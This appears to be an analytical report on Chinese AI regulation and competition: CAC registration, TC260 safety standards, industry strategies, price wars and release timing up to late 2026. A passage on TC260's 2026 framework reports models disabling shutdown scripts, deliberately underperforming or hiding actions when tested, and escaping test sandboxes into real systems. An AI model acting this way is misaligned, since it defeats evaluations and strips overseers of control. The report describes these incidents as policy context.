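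The table shows that announcing a chatbot early gave a company little advantage in reaching the public. Baidu presented its chatbot five months before ByteDance began testing Doubao, but both opened to the public on the same day. Baidu did get some of the early feedback that Robin Li had wanted from its invited testers.

Registration soon became routine. The CAC's list reached 302 services at the end of 2024 and passed 600 by November 2025, the latest total available. Many of these services belong to companies that make products for a single industry. With hundreds of services registered, the requirement is not keeping many serious competitors out of the market, though it can still determine when they enter.

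### What the rule does to competition

The same-day opening in 2023 is the best evidence that registration can restrain a race to release models. A company that rushed its testing in June still could not have opened to the public in July, so it had less to gain from rushing. Shared minimum requirements have a similar effect. If Alibaba spends a month removing forbidden material from its data, it knows Baidu has to do comparable work, so neither company falls behind by being careful in this work.

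But the common starting date was partly a coincidence. Several companies had chatbots ready when the rule came into force, and the CAC cleared them together. Since then, each company has filed when it was ready. A company with experienced lawyers and a good question bank may register faster than a newcomer. Companies can therefore still compete on release speed, and registering quickly has become one way to gain an advantage.

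Some of the companies that take the test also helped to write it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud are listed as drafting organisations for both the 2024 document and the 2025 national standard, and DeepSeek is listed for the second. Neither list includes Tencent or ByteDance by name. Companies that build chatbots know which tests are practical, which is a good reason to include them, but they also have an interest in thresholds that their models can already meet. The main pass mark stayed at 90% between the two documents, although models had improved considerably in that time.

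The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, doubts that the CAC can enforce the standard's stricter provisions. It cites the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they replace their models. The doubt seems most justified for work that nobody outside the company sees, such as obtaining each person's consent before training on their personal information. It applies less to the model's answers, because officials can test those themselves.

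The standard also leaves a gap for open weights. It defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programming interface, and a page for downloading a model's weights is neither. A company that puts an open model into its own chatbot has to register the chatbot, but on the plain wording of this definition it could publish the weights first. Anyone who then offered the model to the Chinese public would have to register that service, while someone who ran it privately would not. The rule therefore controls when a company opens a chatbot to the public much more firmly than when it releases a model's weights.

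The rule sets a common minimum for content security, but its largest limitation is that companies do not have to test whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, help a biologist make a pathogen more dangerous or deceive its testers. Some of the 31 risks do overlap with frontier risk, since a question about promoting terrorism might involve explosives, and one category covers anything else that Chinese law prohibits. Still, registration does not stop companies from neglecting tests of these capabilities if competition leads them to.

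### Frontier risk in the newer documents

In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also named malware and biological and chemical weapons among the dangers. The clause included no test questions or pass mark, so a company could comply without testing for these risks. The provisions of the 2025 standard omit this clause. *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter issue from the research group Concordia AI, concluded that the final standards still focused on current harms and left aside emerging frontier risks.

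Those risks went into a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. The first edition included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to NDTV's *Explained*. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". It also covered the risk that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it significant that Chinese officials had acknowledged this risk, but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from open models.

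TC260 presented the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. It prepared the edition with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee describes AI that is beginning to speed up its own improvement and asks whether AI development could outpace human foresight and control. It also calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

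The new edition is more concrete than its predecessors because TC260 now has incidents to cite. It mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done when they detected a test. Some models reportedly broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the developers, but the last description fits the intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The committee points out that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This also affects the registration test, since a model that recognised the CAC's questions could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

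TC260 sees safety risks in both open and closed release. Besides the familiar weaknesses of open weights, it notes that the developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone and that outsiders struggle to check them.

In the new edition, TC260 has added frontier risk to its older concerns without replacing them. Its idea of AI risk is still much broader than loss of control, and includes biased data, false information about individuals, illegal output and the danger that foreign export controls will cut off China's supply of chips. The chip supply issue is as much a trade dispute as a safety problem.

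Senior officials have spoken in similar terms. President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, listed five security challenges. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she said frontier models had bypassed their sandboxes, the sealed environments used for testing, and gained access to real systems. She also warned that AI was making it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics. Concordia AI put the warnings about biology and loss of control in the headline of its next brief.

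The fifth challenge Wang named was "technological hegemony". She accused unnamed countries of restricting exports and of publishing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. The regulator, which also warned of models escaping from their tests, thereby gave Chinese companies a reason to dismiss unfavorable foreign test results.

Neither the framework nor Wang's remarks bind companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the third edition sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the second edition, argues that the framework is deliberately non-binding. It says the CAC has been slow to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's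 annual updates. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it.

Recommendations can gain force over time. TC260 released its test requirements as a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect 20 months later. If the committee added questions about cyberattacks or pathogens to a future edition, companies would have to prepare for them before registering. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has already begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world.

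## The industries the companies said they would serve

The registration rule covers services for the public, but most of the platform companies expected to earn money from businesses. In announcing their models in 2023, they named the industries that would use them, from banking to coal mining. A model that answers patients' questions can cause different harms from one that writes advertisements, so one might expect a company selling to hospitals to run different tests.

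### The announcements of 2023

| Company and model | Date | Sectors or users named | First named customer or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, ERNIE Bot | 16 March | Search users, cloud customers | Baidu's search engine (planned) |
| Alibaba, Tongyi Qianwen | 11 April | Logistics, media, manufacturing, finance, energy, retail | DingTalk office app, Tmall Genie smart speaker |
| Tencent, industry models | 19 June | Finance, culture and tourism, government, media, education | China Media Group, Shanghai University, Fujian Big Data Group |
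| Huawei, Pangu 3.0 | 7 July | Government, finance, manufacturing, mining, weather | Shandong Energy |
| JD.com, ChatRhino | 13 July | Retail, logistics, finance, health, city services | JD.com's own businesses |
| ByteDance, Doubao | By 17 August | The general public | Chatbot with writing help and English lessons |
| Tencent, Hunyuan | 7 September | Finance, public services, social media, e-commerce, transport, games | 50 of Tencent's own products |

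Baidu started from its two main businesses, search and cloud computing. When it opened ERNIE Bot to everyone in August, it also promised new apps built around AI, according to DW's *China*.

Alibaba Cloud (2023) was more specific about products than about industries. Tongyi Qianwen, now called Qwen, would first go into DingTalk, where it would summarise meetings and draft emails, and into Tmall Genie, where it would tell children stories and suggest recipes. South China Morning Post's *Alibaba says its ChatGPT-like service will be integrated into all products* reported that Daniel Zhang, then Alibaba's chief executive, promised to add the model to every other Alibaba product later. The industries in the table come from a single sentence about what outside developers might build.

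Tencent started with models for particular industries, opening what it called a "curated store" of them in June, and presented its general model, Hunyuan, only in September. Its first clients included the state broadcaster, China Media Group (Jiang, *Tencent jumps on ChatGPT bandwagon by rolling out LLM for corporate clients*). Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, argued that most companies did not need general AI and wanted suitable models at a reasonable cost (TechNode, *Tencent releases large-scale model product Tencent Cloud MaaS*, 2023).

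Tencent's industry counts should be read with some caution, because the number of industries doubled while the number of solutions changed little. In June it had about 50 ready-made solutions for 10 industries, and by September it was advertising "more than 50" for 20.

Huawei moved furthest away from chatbots. Zhang Ping'an, the head of its cloud business, said that Pangu was not designed for "writing poems", and individuals could not use it, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils updated AI large model* (2023). Pangu 3.0 had three layers. The bottom layer held five general models, including ones for language, images and prediction. The middle layer adapted them to industries, and the top layer adapted them to single tasks. Xinhua's *Chinese tech giant Huawei launches latest AI model* (2023) lists the middle layer's industries as government, finance, manufacturing, mining and weather. Huawei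 trained the government model on more than 200,000 records, including policy documents and data from public hotlines, according to THISDAY's *Huawei Cloud Launches Pangu Models 3.0, Ascend AI Cloud Services* (2023).

Much of Pangu was not a language model like ChatGPT. The weather model learned from 43 years of weather data, and the railway model analyzed photographs of freight cars. On 18 July Huawei and Shandong Energy launched the mining model, which they called the first commercial large AI model for the energy sector (PR Newswire's *Shandong Energy and Huawei Launch World's First Commercial Large AI Model* (2023)).

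JD.com, an online retailer with its own warehouses and delivery network, planned to use ChatRhino itself before selling it. According to *JD.com Introduces ChatRhino* (Wang and Yang, 2023), the company planned to build the model on its own operations, improve it in demanding industrial settings by the end of 2023, and open it fully to commercial customers in early 2024. Cao Peng, who heads JD.com's cloud business, said at the launch that companies should not use AI only for "chatting and drawing" (Bloomberg, 2023).

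ByteDance wanted people to chat with Doubao and named no industry it would serve. Anyone invited to the first test could sign in with a Douyin account and use the chatbot to talk, write or practise English, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's subsidiary tests its AI robot Doubao* (2023).

### Why the lists follow existing businesses

JD.com's training data shows why a platform would start with an industry it already serves. The company trained ChatRhino on 70% general data and 30% data from its own supply chain. It sold more than 10 million products of its own and 50 million industrial ones, and had eight million business clients, according to *The Future of Industry Marketing with JD.com's AI-Powered Solutions* (2023). A competitor could gather similar general text from the web but could not get JD.com's records of what sold, where and how fast.

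Existing products also supply users. DingTalk's users already held their meetings there, so Alibaba could offer them meeting summaries without persuading them to install a new program. Boehmer's *Alibaba Cloud, Qwen and our Group* shows that the group also runs health, finance, logistics, travel and map services. Alibaba therefore had somewhere to try the model in most of the industries it named.

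The third reason is the cloud contract, since Alibaba's model was partly a way to sell its cloud services. A business that wants its own version of a model usually fine-tunes it on its own documents. If those documents are already on Alibaba's servers, training there is easier and safer, and the customer then pays Alibaba for computing whenever someone uses the customized model. Alibaba offered this service on the day it announced Tongyi Qianwen, and introduced cheaper computing and storage in the same press release.

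Huawei is a partial exception because it owns no coal mines or railways, so it depended on its customers for both the data and the problem to solve. But it did have those customers when it launched Pangu 3.0. China Daily reported at the time that the models were already in use in more than 10 industries and 400 "business scenarios", a term Huawei did not define.

Tong argued for industry models on different grounds, saying they are more reliable. General models learn from public text full of errors, rumours and bias, he said, and their mistakes could expose a company to legal liability or a public relations crisis (China Daily). The argument has some merit, since accurate train times matter more in a travel company's chatbot than knowledge of Tang poetry. But Tong was also selling industry models when Tencent had no general model to show, and he gave no source for his claim in a July speech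 that general models solve "up to 80 percent" of problems.

The companies' lists of industries overlapped. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and JD.com all named finance, which was attractive because banks have large budgets and many documents. Huawei and Tencent also both wanted government work. The companies might have competed less if each had kept to its own industries.

### Selling to businesses before the public could log in

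Alibaba let businesses in China test Tongyi Qianwen from 11 April 2023, five months before it could open the model to the public. *Alibaba to Embed Its New ChatGPT-like Chatbot Across Its Platforms* (Xu, 2023) reports that these businesses could also adapt the model to their own needs. Tencent opened Hunyuan to businesses on the day it presented the model, about a week before it began giving the public access.

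The registration rule allowed this because the public could not yet use either model. A bank could give its staff an assistant built on Tongyi Qianwen without the bank or Alibaba first passing the regulator's test. The test would be required if the bank put the same assistant in its app for account holders. In *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses*, Tong (2023) described an early Tencent example that also served the public, a customer service robot that planned holidays and gave travellers links to book them. Tencent built it with a large online travel company.

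Registration therefore constrained release dates less in the business market. A company that finished its model early could start signing customers at once and use what it learned from them. The developer and the customer decided privately what checks to run before such a release. These checks may have been extensive, since a customer such as a bank has its own regulator and a reputation to lose.

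### What became of the plans

ByteDance's plan changed the most. It was the only company that named no industry in 2023, and it now leads the Chinese market for models sold through the cloud. Its chatbot, Doubao, overtook ERNIE Bot in popularity within nine months (Zhang, *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*, 2024) and had 157 million monthly users by August 2025 (Chow, *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*). When the app had 51 million users, Jiang noted in *China's hottest AI bot?* that it was still unclear how ByteDance would profit from it. By then ByteDance was also selling the model to businesses through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, which launched the service in May 2024, when the app had 26 million monthly users (Caixin Global, *ByteDance enters AI arena with Doubao*, 2024).

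Huawei changed its target industries the least. In September 2025 Huawei Cloud still listed government, finance, manufacturing, coal mining and railways, and it counted more than 500 scenarios for its Pangu models in over 30 industries. That is three times as many industries as in 2023 but only about a quarter more scenarios, so either the newer industries use Pangu in few scenarios or Huawei has changed how it counts.

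ChatRhino is harder to track. JD.com built it mainly to run its own shops and warehouses, where it could be useful even though Alibaba did not compare it with Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba's list has moved towards professional work. Its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, is intended for 3D modelling, game development, precision manufacturing, finance, law and healthcare (Singh, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*). Only finance and manufacturing were also on the 2023 list. In a company demonstration for car makers, the model checked machining instructions for mistakes before any metal was cut, and reduced the manual programming time for a part from 475 minutes to 24. On Work360, Alibaba's own benchmark covering 721 specialised fields, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with the previous flagship to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max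 AI model*.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on its cloud and in its tools for office work and programming, but reports of the launch do not mention its smart speaker, Tmall Genie. The company is now pursuing its promise to rebuild all its products in a different way, by putting shopping and food delivery inside the Qwen app.

#### Tencent's WorkBuddy

Tencent's most successful AI product for businesses is WorkBuddy, a desktop agent rather than an industry model, which it released on 9 March 2026. A user describes a task, and the program breaks it into steps, opens files and tools, and produces a document or an analysis. Tencent presented it as an easier version of OpenClaw, an agent popular with programmers but difficult to set up. More than 2,000 of Tencent's non-technical employees had tried WorkBuddy before its release, according to CnTechPost's *Tencent debuts WorkBuddy as easy-to-use version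 of OpenClaw* (2026). Alibaba had opened its own desktop agent, QoderWork, to everyone six days before WorkBuddy's release.

Tencent lets users in China run WorkBuddy on DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi or MiniMax models instead of its own, and send it instructions through Alibaba's DingTalk or ByteDance's office app, Feishu. Tencent seems to care more about owning the program people work in than about whose model it runs on.

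Tencent now serves different industries through roles built into WorkBuddy. The program had more than 100 built-in "expert roles" when it launched abroad in May, covering fields such as finance, law and marketing (TechNode's *Tencent launches WorkBuddy productivity AI agent for global users* (2026)). Adding a role is presumably much cheaper than training a model for each industry. At a conference in June, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Shunyu Yao, said that the distinguishing feature of large language models is their ability to generalise across tasks (Tencent (2026)). Tong, who shared the stage with him, still talked about building AI around real situations and the data they produce, but the separate industry models he had been selling three years earlier were no longer central to Tencent's plan.

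Tencent claims that WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users, who together use 100 trillion tokens a day, and that 60 of China's 100 biggest companies are customers, according to am730's *第三季績遜預期 騰訊：中國百強企業六成採用WorkBuddy*. Tencent also reported annualised revenue of more than $500 million, extrapolated from the latest seven days. No outsider has checked these numbers, and companies count as customers regardless of how many accounts they have bought.

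Taken at face value, these figures mean that people use WorkBuddy heavily and pay little for it. Each daily user consumes about 10 million tokens a day and brings in about $50 a year, so Tencent earns roughly 1.4 US cents per million tokens. WorkBuddy's annualised revenue is about 0.4% of Tencent's total revenue at the third quarter's rate. Tencent calls WorkBuddy the most used AI product in China as measured by tokens, but Doubao already had about eight times as many daily users in February.

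#### Cloud revenue

AI has increased the companies' cloud sales. Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Global Times reported that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% and that the company expects its AI-related products to bring in more than $10 billion a year.

These totals combine all customers, so it is less clear that the industries named in 2023 account for the growth. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, credited both WorkBuddy and the company's decision to rent out more of its computing power (The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*). A year earlier, a chip shortage had forced Tencent to keep most of its chips for itself, so some of the increase comes from customers who were already waiting. The growth has also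 been expensive. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on capital investment in the quarter, and its free cash flow was negative for the second quarter running.

### Whether the choice of industry changed the safety work

Serving these industries changed one part of the companies' safety work, the protection of customers' data. In his July 2023 speech, Tong advised businesses to guard sensitive records during training, and offered private installations, access controls and encryption. A bank or a hospital would insist on these before sharing its files. These measures are *anquan* in the sense of security. They keep a patient's records from leaking, but don't stop the model from giving the patient bad advice.

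In healthcare, JD.com advertised how quickly it could turn ChatRhino into a medical model. It demonstrated that one or two engineers could do in minutes what had taken more than ten scientists a week. JD Health planned to use its version as a foundation for telemedicine, in which doctors treat patients remotely. A sensible test would have doctors judge the model's answers to realistic questions, and would count how often it failed to tell someone with chest pain to go to hospital. JD.com's release includes no such test and no restriction on what the model may tell patients, though it is a sales document, and JD Health may have done this work without publishing it.

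Huawei came closer to publishing an industry-specific safety result. Huawei (2023) claimed that its mining model recognised problems on coal conveyors, such as oversized lumps, with up to 98% accuracy. It also said that its railway model could discard 95% of the fault-free photographs of freight cars, so that inspectors could concentrate on the rest. But Huawei did not report how many photographs of faults the railway model wrongly discarded, which is the most important number for safety. If 1,000 photographs in a million show a fault and the model discards 1% of those, inspectors never see ten photographs that show faults.

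In finance, the best public figure measures ability. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship in August 2026, had the top score on a benchmark of banking tasks, 51.3%, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It failed almost half the tasks. The score does not show whether a failure means the model gave up or changed the wrong account, a difference that matters a great deal to a bank. Alibaba released the model without a technical report or a model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits.

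Qwen4-Max came with more safeguards, but they concern cyberattacks and weapons. Alibaba named medicine, law and finance as uses for the model but announced no safeguards specific to advice in those fields. The weapons safeguards do overlap with one part of healthcare, drug design. Alibaba had the model design 24 candidate molecules in an experiment on Alzheimer's disease, and someone could misuse the same ability to design a poison. That risk is a reason to restrict certain chemistry, but such restrictions do not help a patient who asks about two medicines that should not be taken together.

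Chinese developers rarely publish safety results of any kind, so the lack of medical or financial ones is not surprising. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from leading developers. The state's rules distinguish slightly between industries, since TC260's list of risks includes inaccurate answers for services such as medical advice. Hospitals and banks can also demand tests in their contracts, and a company competing for their business has good reason to agree. But the results would normally go only to the customer, so patients and account holders would have to trust that someone had reviewed them.

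## Price cuts and release dates from 2024 to 2026

By 2024 a Chinese bank or hospital could choose among several similar language models, and the platform companies began to compete on price. From then until November 2026 they repeatedly cut prices, gave money away or released models within days of one another. Some of these moves were clearly responses to a rival, but others would have happened on the same dates anyway because of a holiday, an earnings report or the company's own schedule.

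These companies release models so often that two releases can fall close together by chance. Suppose seven companies each release a model every 60 days, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of the other six releases a model in the week after any given release is 1 − (1 − 7/60)⁶, or about 52%. The chance that one does so within four hours is under 2%. Holidays and results days push companies towards the same dates, so coincidences are probably more common than these figures suggest. A one-week gap is therefore weak evidence that one company reacted to another unless there is other evidence, such as a price just below the rival's or a plainly unfinished product.

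### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek, which belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, set off the price war. On 6 May 2024 it released its V2 model and charged 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for ERNIE 4.0, its best model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Within 16 days ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all announced very low prices too.

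| Date | Company | Model | New price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | V2 | 1 yuan in, 2 yuan out |
| 11 or 13 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 1 yuan, down from 5 |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao Pro | 0.8 yuan |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | 0.5 yuan in, down from 20 |
| 21 May, hours later | Baidu | ERNIE Speed, ERNIE Lite | Free for businesses |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite | Free |
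| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-Pro | 70% cheaper |

KrASIA gives Zhipu's date as 11 May, while *Baidu Follows Alibaba’s Steep LLM Price Cut* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) gives it as 13 May.

ByteDance announced that Doubao's main model cost businesses 99.3% less than the industry average. Lv (2024) reported in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* that Tan Dai, the president of ByteDance's cloud arm, put that average at 0.12 yuan per thousand tokens. That equals 120 yuan per million, the price Baidu charged for ERNIE 4.0. ByteDance's price was only 20% lower than DeepSeek's from nine days earlier.

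Alibaba's cut looks most like a response to a competitor, because its new price was just below ByteDance's. Baidu responded four hours after Alibaba by making two of its lighter models free. It had been charging businesses for both since March. The offer did not include ERNIE 4.0.

The companies gave other reasons for the cuts. Tan said that lower costs would bring AI into wider use, and that a good model needs heavy use to improve. Robin Li had made a similar argument about feedback when he promised ERNIE Bot in 2023. One of Alibaba's cloud executives told China Daily that the company wanted to speed up the adoption of AI in China. Zhang Junlin, who ran research on new technologies at the social media company Sina Weibo, said more bluntly that when one internet company cuts its prices the others must follow, because their models had become too similar to keep customers in any other way (Zheng,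 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*).

Rivalry over language models was only part of the reason for the price cuts. BusinessLIVE's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (2024) pointed out that Alibaba and Tencent had already been cutting their cloud prices for months, and cheap models help sell cloud services. Running a model had also become cheaper. KrASIA calculated that High-Flyer could make a gross profit of more than 70% on a fully used server, so it could charge a low price without making a loss. ByteDance announced its price at a launch event for nine models, which it cannot have prepared in the nine days since DeepSeek's release, although it could have changed the price as late as the night before.

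Start-ups without a cloud business had less to gain from cutting prices. Kai-Fu Lee, the head of 01.AI, refused to lower the price of his newest model from 20 yuan per million tokens, saying that price wars hurt everyone. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) describes deep discounts as the usual tactic of large Chinese companies and lists similar price wars in online shopping, electric cars and consumer devices.

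Most of the May price cuts applied to models that customers of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent could already use, so they did not bring any release forward. A company can cut prices quickly, without new training or testing. Price cuts affect safety more slowly and less directly than an earlier release would. Lower margins leave less money for work that brings in no revenue, such as safety testing, and wider use means that any fault the developer missed reaches more people.

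### The response to DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a much better model. Over the following months, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu responded in different ways.

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max at the Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January, little more than a week after DeepSeek released R1. The holiday is a strange time to release a model that programmers and businesses pay for, because their offices are closed, so the timing makes it more likely that Alibaba was reacting to R1. But a model of that size takes months to train, so Alibaba must have been working on it long before R1 appeared. R1 can only have affected how much longer Alibaba tested and improved the model before releasing it.

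Tencent was able to add DeepSeek's R1 to its own chatbot, Yuanbao, quickly because the model's weights were open. Its users got a leading model without waiting for the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan. Open weights can reduce the pressure to rush, since a company that is behind can offer a rival's model while it finishes its own. But Tencent had no say in what DeepSeek had filtered from the training data or taught the model to refuse, though it could test the finished model and screen its inputs and outputs.

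Baidu cut its prices before it changed its release policy. On 13 February 2025 it announced that ERNIE Bot would be free for everyone from 1 April, together with a new search function. It had been charging 59.90 yuan (about $8) a month for the version with its best model. Baidu's shares rose by as much as 12% that day and closed about 5.5% higher, according to Lim (2025), in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*.

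Baidu credited the change to lower inference costs, meaning the cost of running a trained model. Lower costs explain how Baidu could afford to stop charging, but not why it wanted to. Lim offers a better explanation, that DeepSeek and ByteDance had both released cheap services in January. ERNIE Bot had also fallen behind Doubao before R1 came out. Baidu announced the change seven weeks before it took effect. Users who know that a service will soon be free have a reason to wait for it, so Baidu could benefit from the announcement before it stopped charging.

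Baidu then released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025, probably because DeepSeek had succeeded with open weights. Lower running costs do not explain the release, but other reasons may have mattered, since it came five months after DeepSeek's success. Baidu's return to a closed release with ERNIE 5.0 suggests that it had treated openness as a tactic.

### The Spring Festival campaigns of 2026

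Chinese families give one another money in red envelopes at the Lunar New Year, and internet companies have long used digital versions to attract users. In 2015 Tencent gave away red envelopes through WeChat and gained on Alipay, which then dominated mobile payments, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). In 2026 the platforms used the same method to promote their chatbots.

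| Company and app | Announced | Began | Confirmed spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, ERNIE | 25 January | 26 January | 500 million yuan |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 25 January | 1 February | 1 billion yuan |
| Alibaba, Qwen | 2 February | 6 February | 3 billion yuan |
| ByteDance, Doubao | 10 February | Main event on 16 February | No total; cash and more than 100,000 prizes |

The three confirmed sums total 4.5 billion yuan, or about $650 million. ByteDance gave away prizes including robots and cars during the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year's Eve television show. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) reports a figure of nearly 20 billion yuan, but it covers ByteDance's AI development and partnerships for the year, so it is not comparable with these sums.

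Baidu and Tencent announced their giveaways on the same Sunday, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). Neither could have organised a giveaway of that size in a few hours, so the Lunar New Year holiday explains the shared date better than imitation does. Alibaba had also started preparing for the holiday early, connecting Qwen to its shopping and travel services on 15 January, as Caixin Global's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026) reports.

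The sums look more like a reaction. Alibaba announced its figure eight days after its rivals announced theirs, and it was exactly twice their combined total. When Alibaba made its pledge on 2 February, ByteDance already had the gala partnership but had not announced a cash giveaway. It had announced one by 10 February.

On 6 February, the day Alibaba's campaign began, Tencent's WeChat blocked the links that Qwen users were sending to friends to share vouchers. WeChat said the campaign amounted to harassment and spoiled the service for its users. The next day Alibaba extended the giveaway to the end of the month, TRT World (2026) reported.

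The money attracted users. Qwen had 73.5 million daily users on 7 February, only about 5 million fewer than Doubao, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). The detailed numbers come from a summary that Caixin labels as AI-generated, so they may be inaccurate. The Straits Times reported a lower figure for Qwen, 58 million daily users, perhaps because some people left after getting their vouchers. More than 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features during the campaign. If Alibaba spent the whole three billion yuan on them, each cost it about 23 yuan, or a little over $3.

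Many of these users were new to chatbots. The companies wanted to reach older people and residents of smaller cities, and 49% of participants in Yuanbao's giveaway lived in third-tier cities or smaller places. Such users may be less likely to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

A company can postpone an ordinary launch if it finds a serious fault in its chatbot, but ByteDance also could not move the date of a giveaway tied to the televised New Year's Eve gala. It released Doubao 2.0 on 14 February, two days before the gala. If it used the new model that night, users had only a weekend to find faults before the app handled 1.9 billion interactions.

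### The releases of November 2026

Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November 2026. Baidu published the raw parameters of ERNIE 5.5 Flash the next day and a preview of the finished model on 11 November, though Global Times dates the preview to 12 November. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen4-Max in the first half of the month. Tencent followed with Hy4 flash, its cheaper model, on 16 November.

Tencent released Hy4 mostly on its own timetable. It told investors on 12 August that the model was in training and released a preview with open weights on 28 August. Since rebuilding its training infrastructure in February, it had produced a major version about every two months, according to Exame's *Tencent lança novo modelo e diz superar Z.ai e Moonshot* (2026). The final version came 68 days after the preview, in line with that pace. Tencent still showed some sign of hurry, because it didn't wait to publish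 everything together. On the day of the announcement, it said it would publish the weights and the technical safety documents in the following days, as Exame's *Tencent lança Hy4* (2026) reports.

Hy4 flash cannot have been a reply to Baidu's or Alibaba's November models, because Tencent had already named it as its next release on 4 November. Its price could still have been a response to competitors. Tencent advertised that a typical office task cost one eighth as much with Hy4 flash as with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at peak-hour prices. The list price was about 92% below Hy4's for input and 89% below for output, according to *Tencent-Aktie* (2026), a German stock market report. Tencent then took another 50% off until the end of the month and made the model free inside WorkBuddy.

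Baidu's case is harder to judge. It could not have trained a model in response to Hy4 in one day, but it could have decided overnight to publish one it already had. Six days later, Baidu called the preview an intermediate version. A company under no pressure would have less reason to release such a version, although it might want feedback from developers. But Baidu also launched a platform for trading models and two models for businesses at about the same time, which looks more like a planned launch than a hurried response to Tencent.

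Alibaba's preview shows the clearest signs of haste. The company gave no parameter count, benchmark scores, date for the full version or plan for open weights, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews. It published comparisons with rival models at the wider launch. A developer usually publishes scores when it has good ones, so Alibaba either had not finished measuring the model or wanted its name in the news first. But a preview is also a cautious way to release a model. Only subscribers paying 39 to 312 yuan a month could use this one, and it stayed on Alibaba's servers.

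Earnings dates also help explain why releases cluster. Tencent released Hy4 flash on a Monday and reported its quarterly results that Wednesday, and Alibaba reported the next day. Executives like to have a new model to discuss when investors ask about AI spending. Because Chinese companies report their results in the same few weeks, some releases would cluster even if the companies ignored one another's plans.

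Chip supply also affects release dates. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told analysts that new computing capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of new models "more controllable". He seems to have meant that Alibaba's release dates still depend partly on how many chips it can get. Alibaba's subscription also gave a discount between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., which makes sense if its chips would otherwise be idle at night.

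Prices had changed less since 2024 than these discounts suggest. Hy4 flash cost 0.5 yuan per million input tokens, the same as Qwen-Long after Alibaba's cut in May 2024, and its output price of 2 yuan matched DeepSeek V2's, though it was a far better model than either. The best models still cost much more. Hy4's list price was 6 yuan for input and 18 yuan for output, and in August Alibaba had charged 12 and 36 yuan for Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026).

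### A mathematical model of a race

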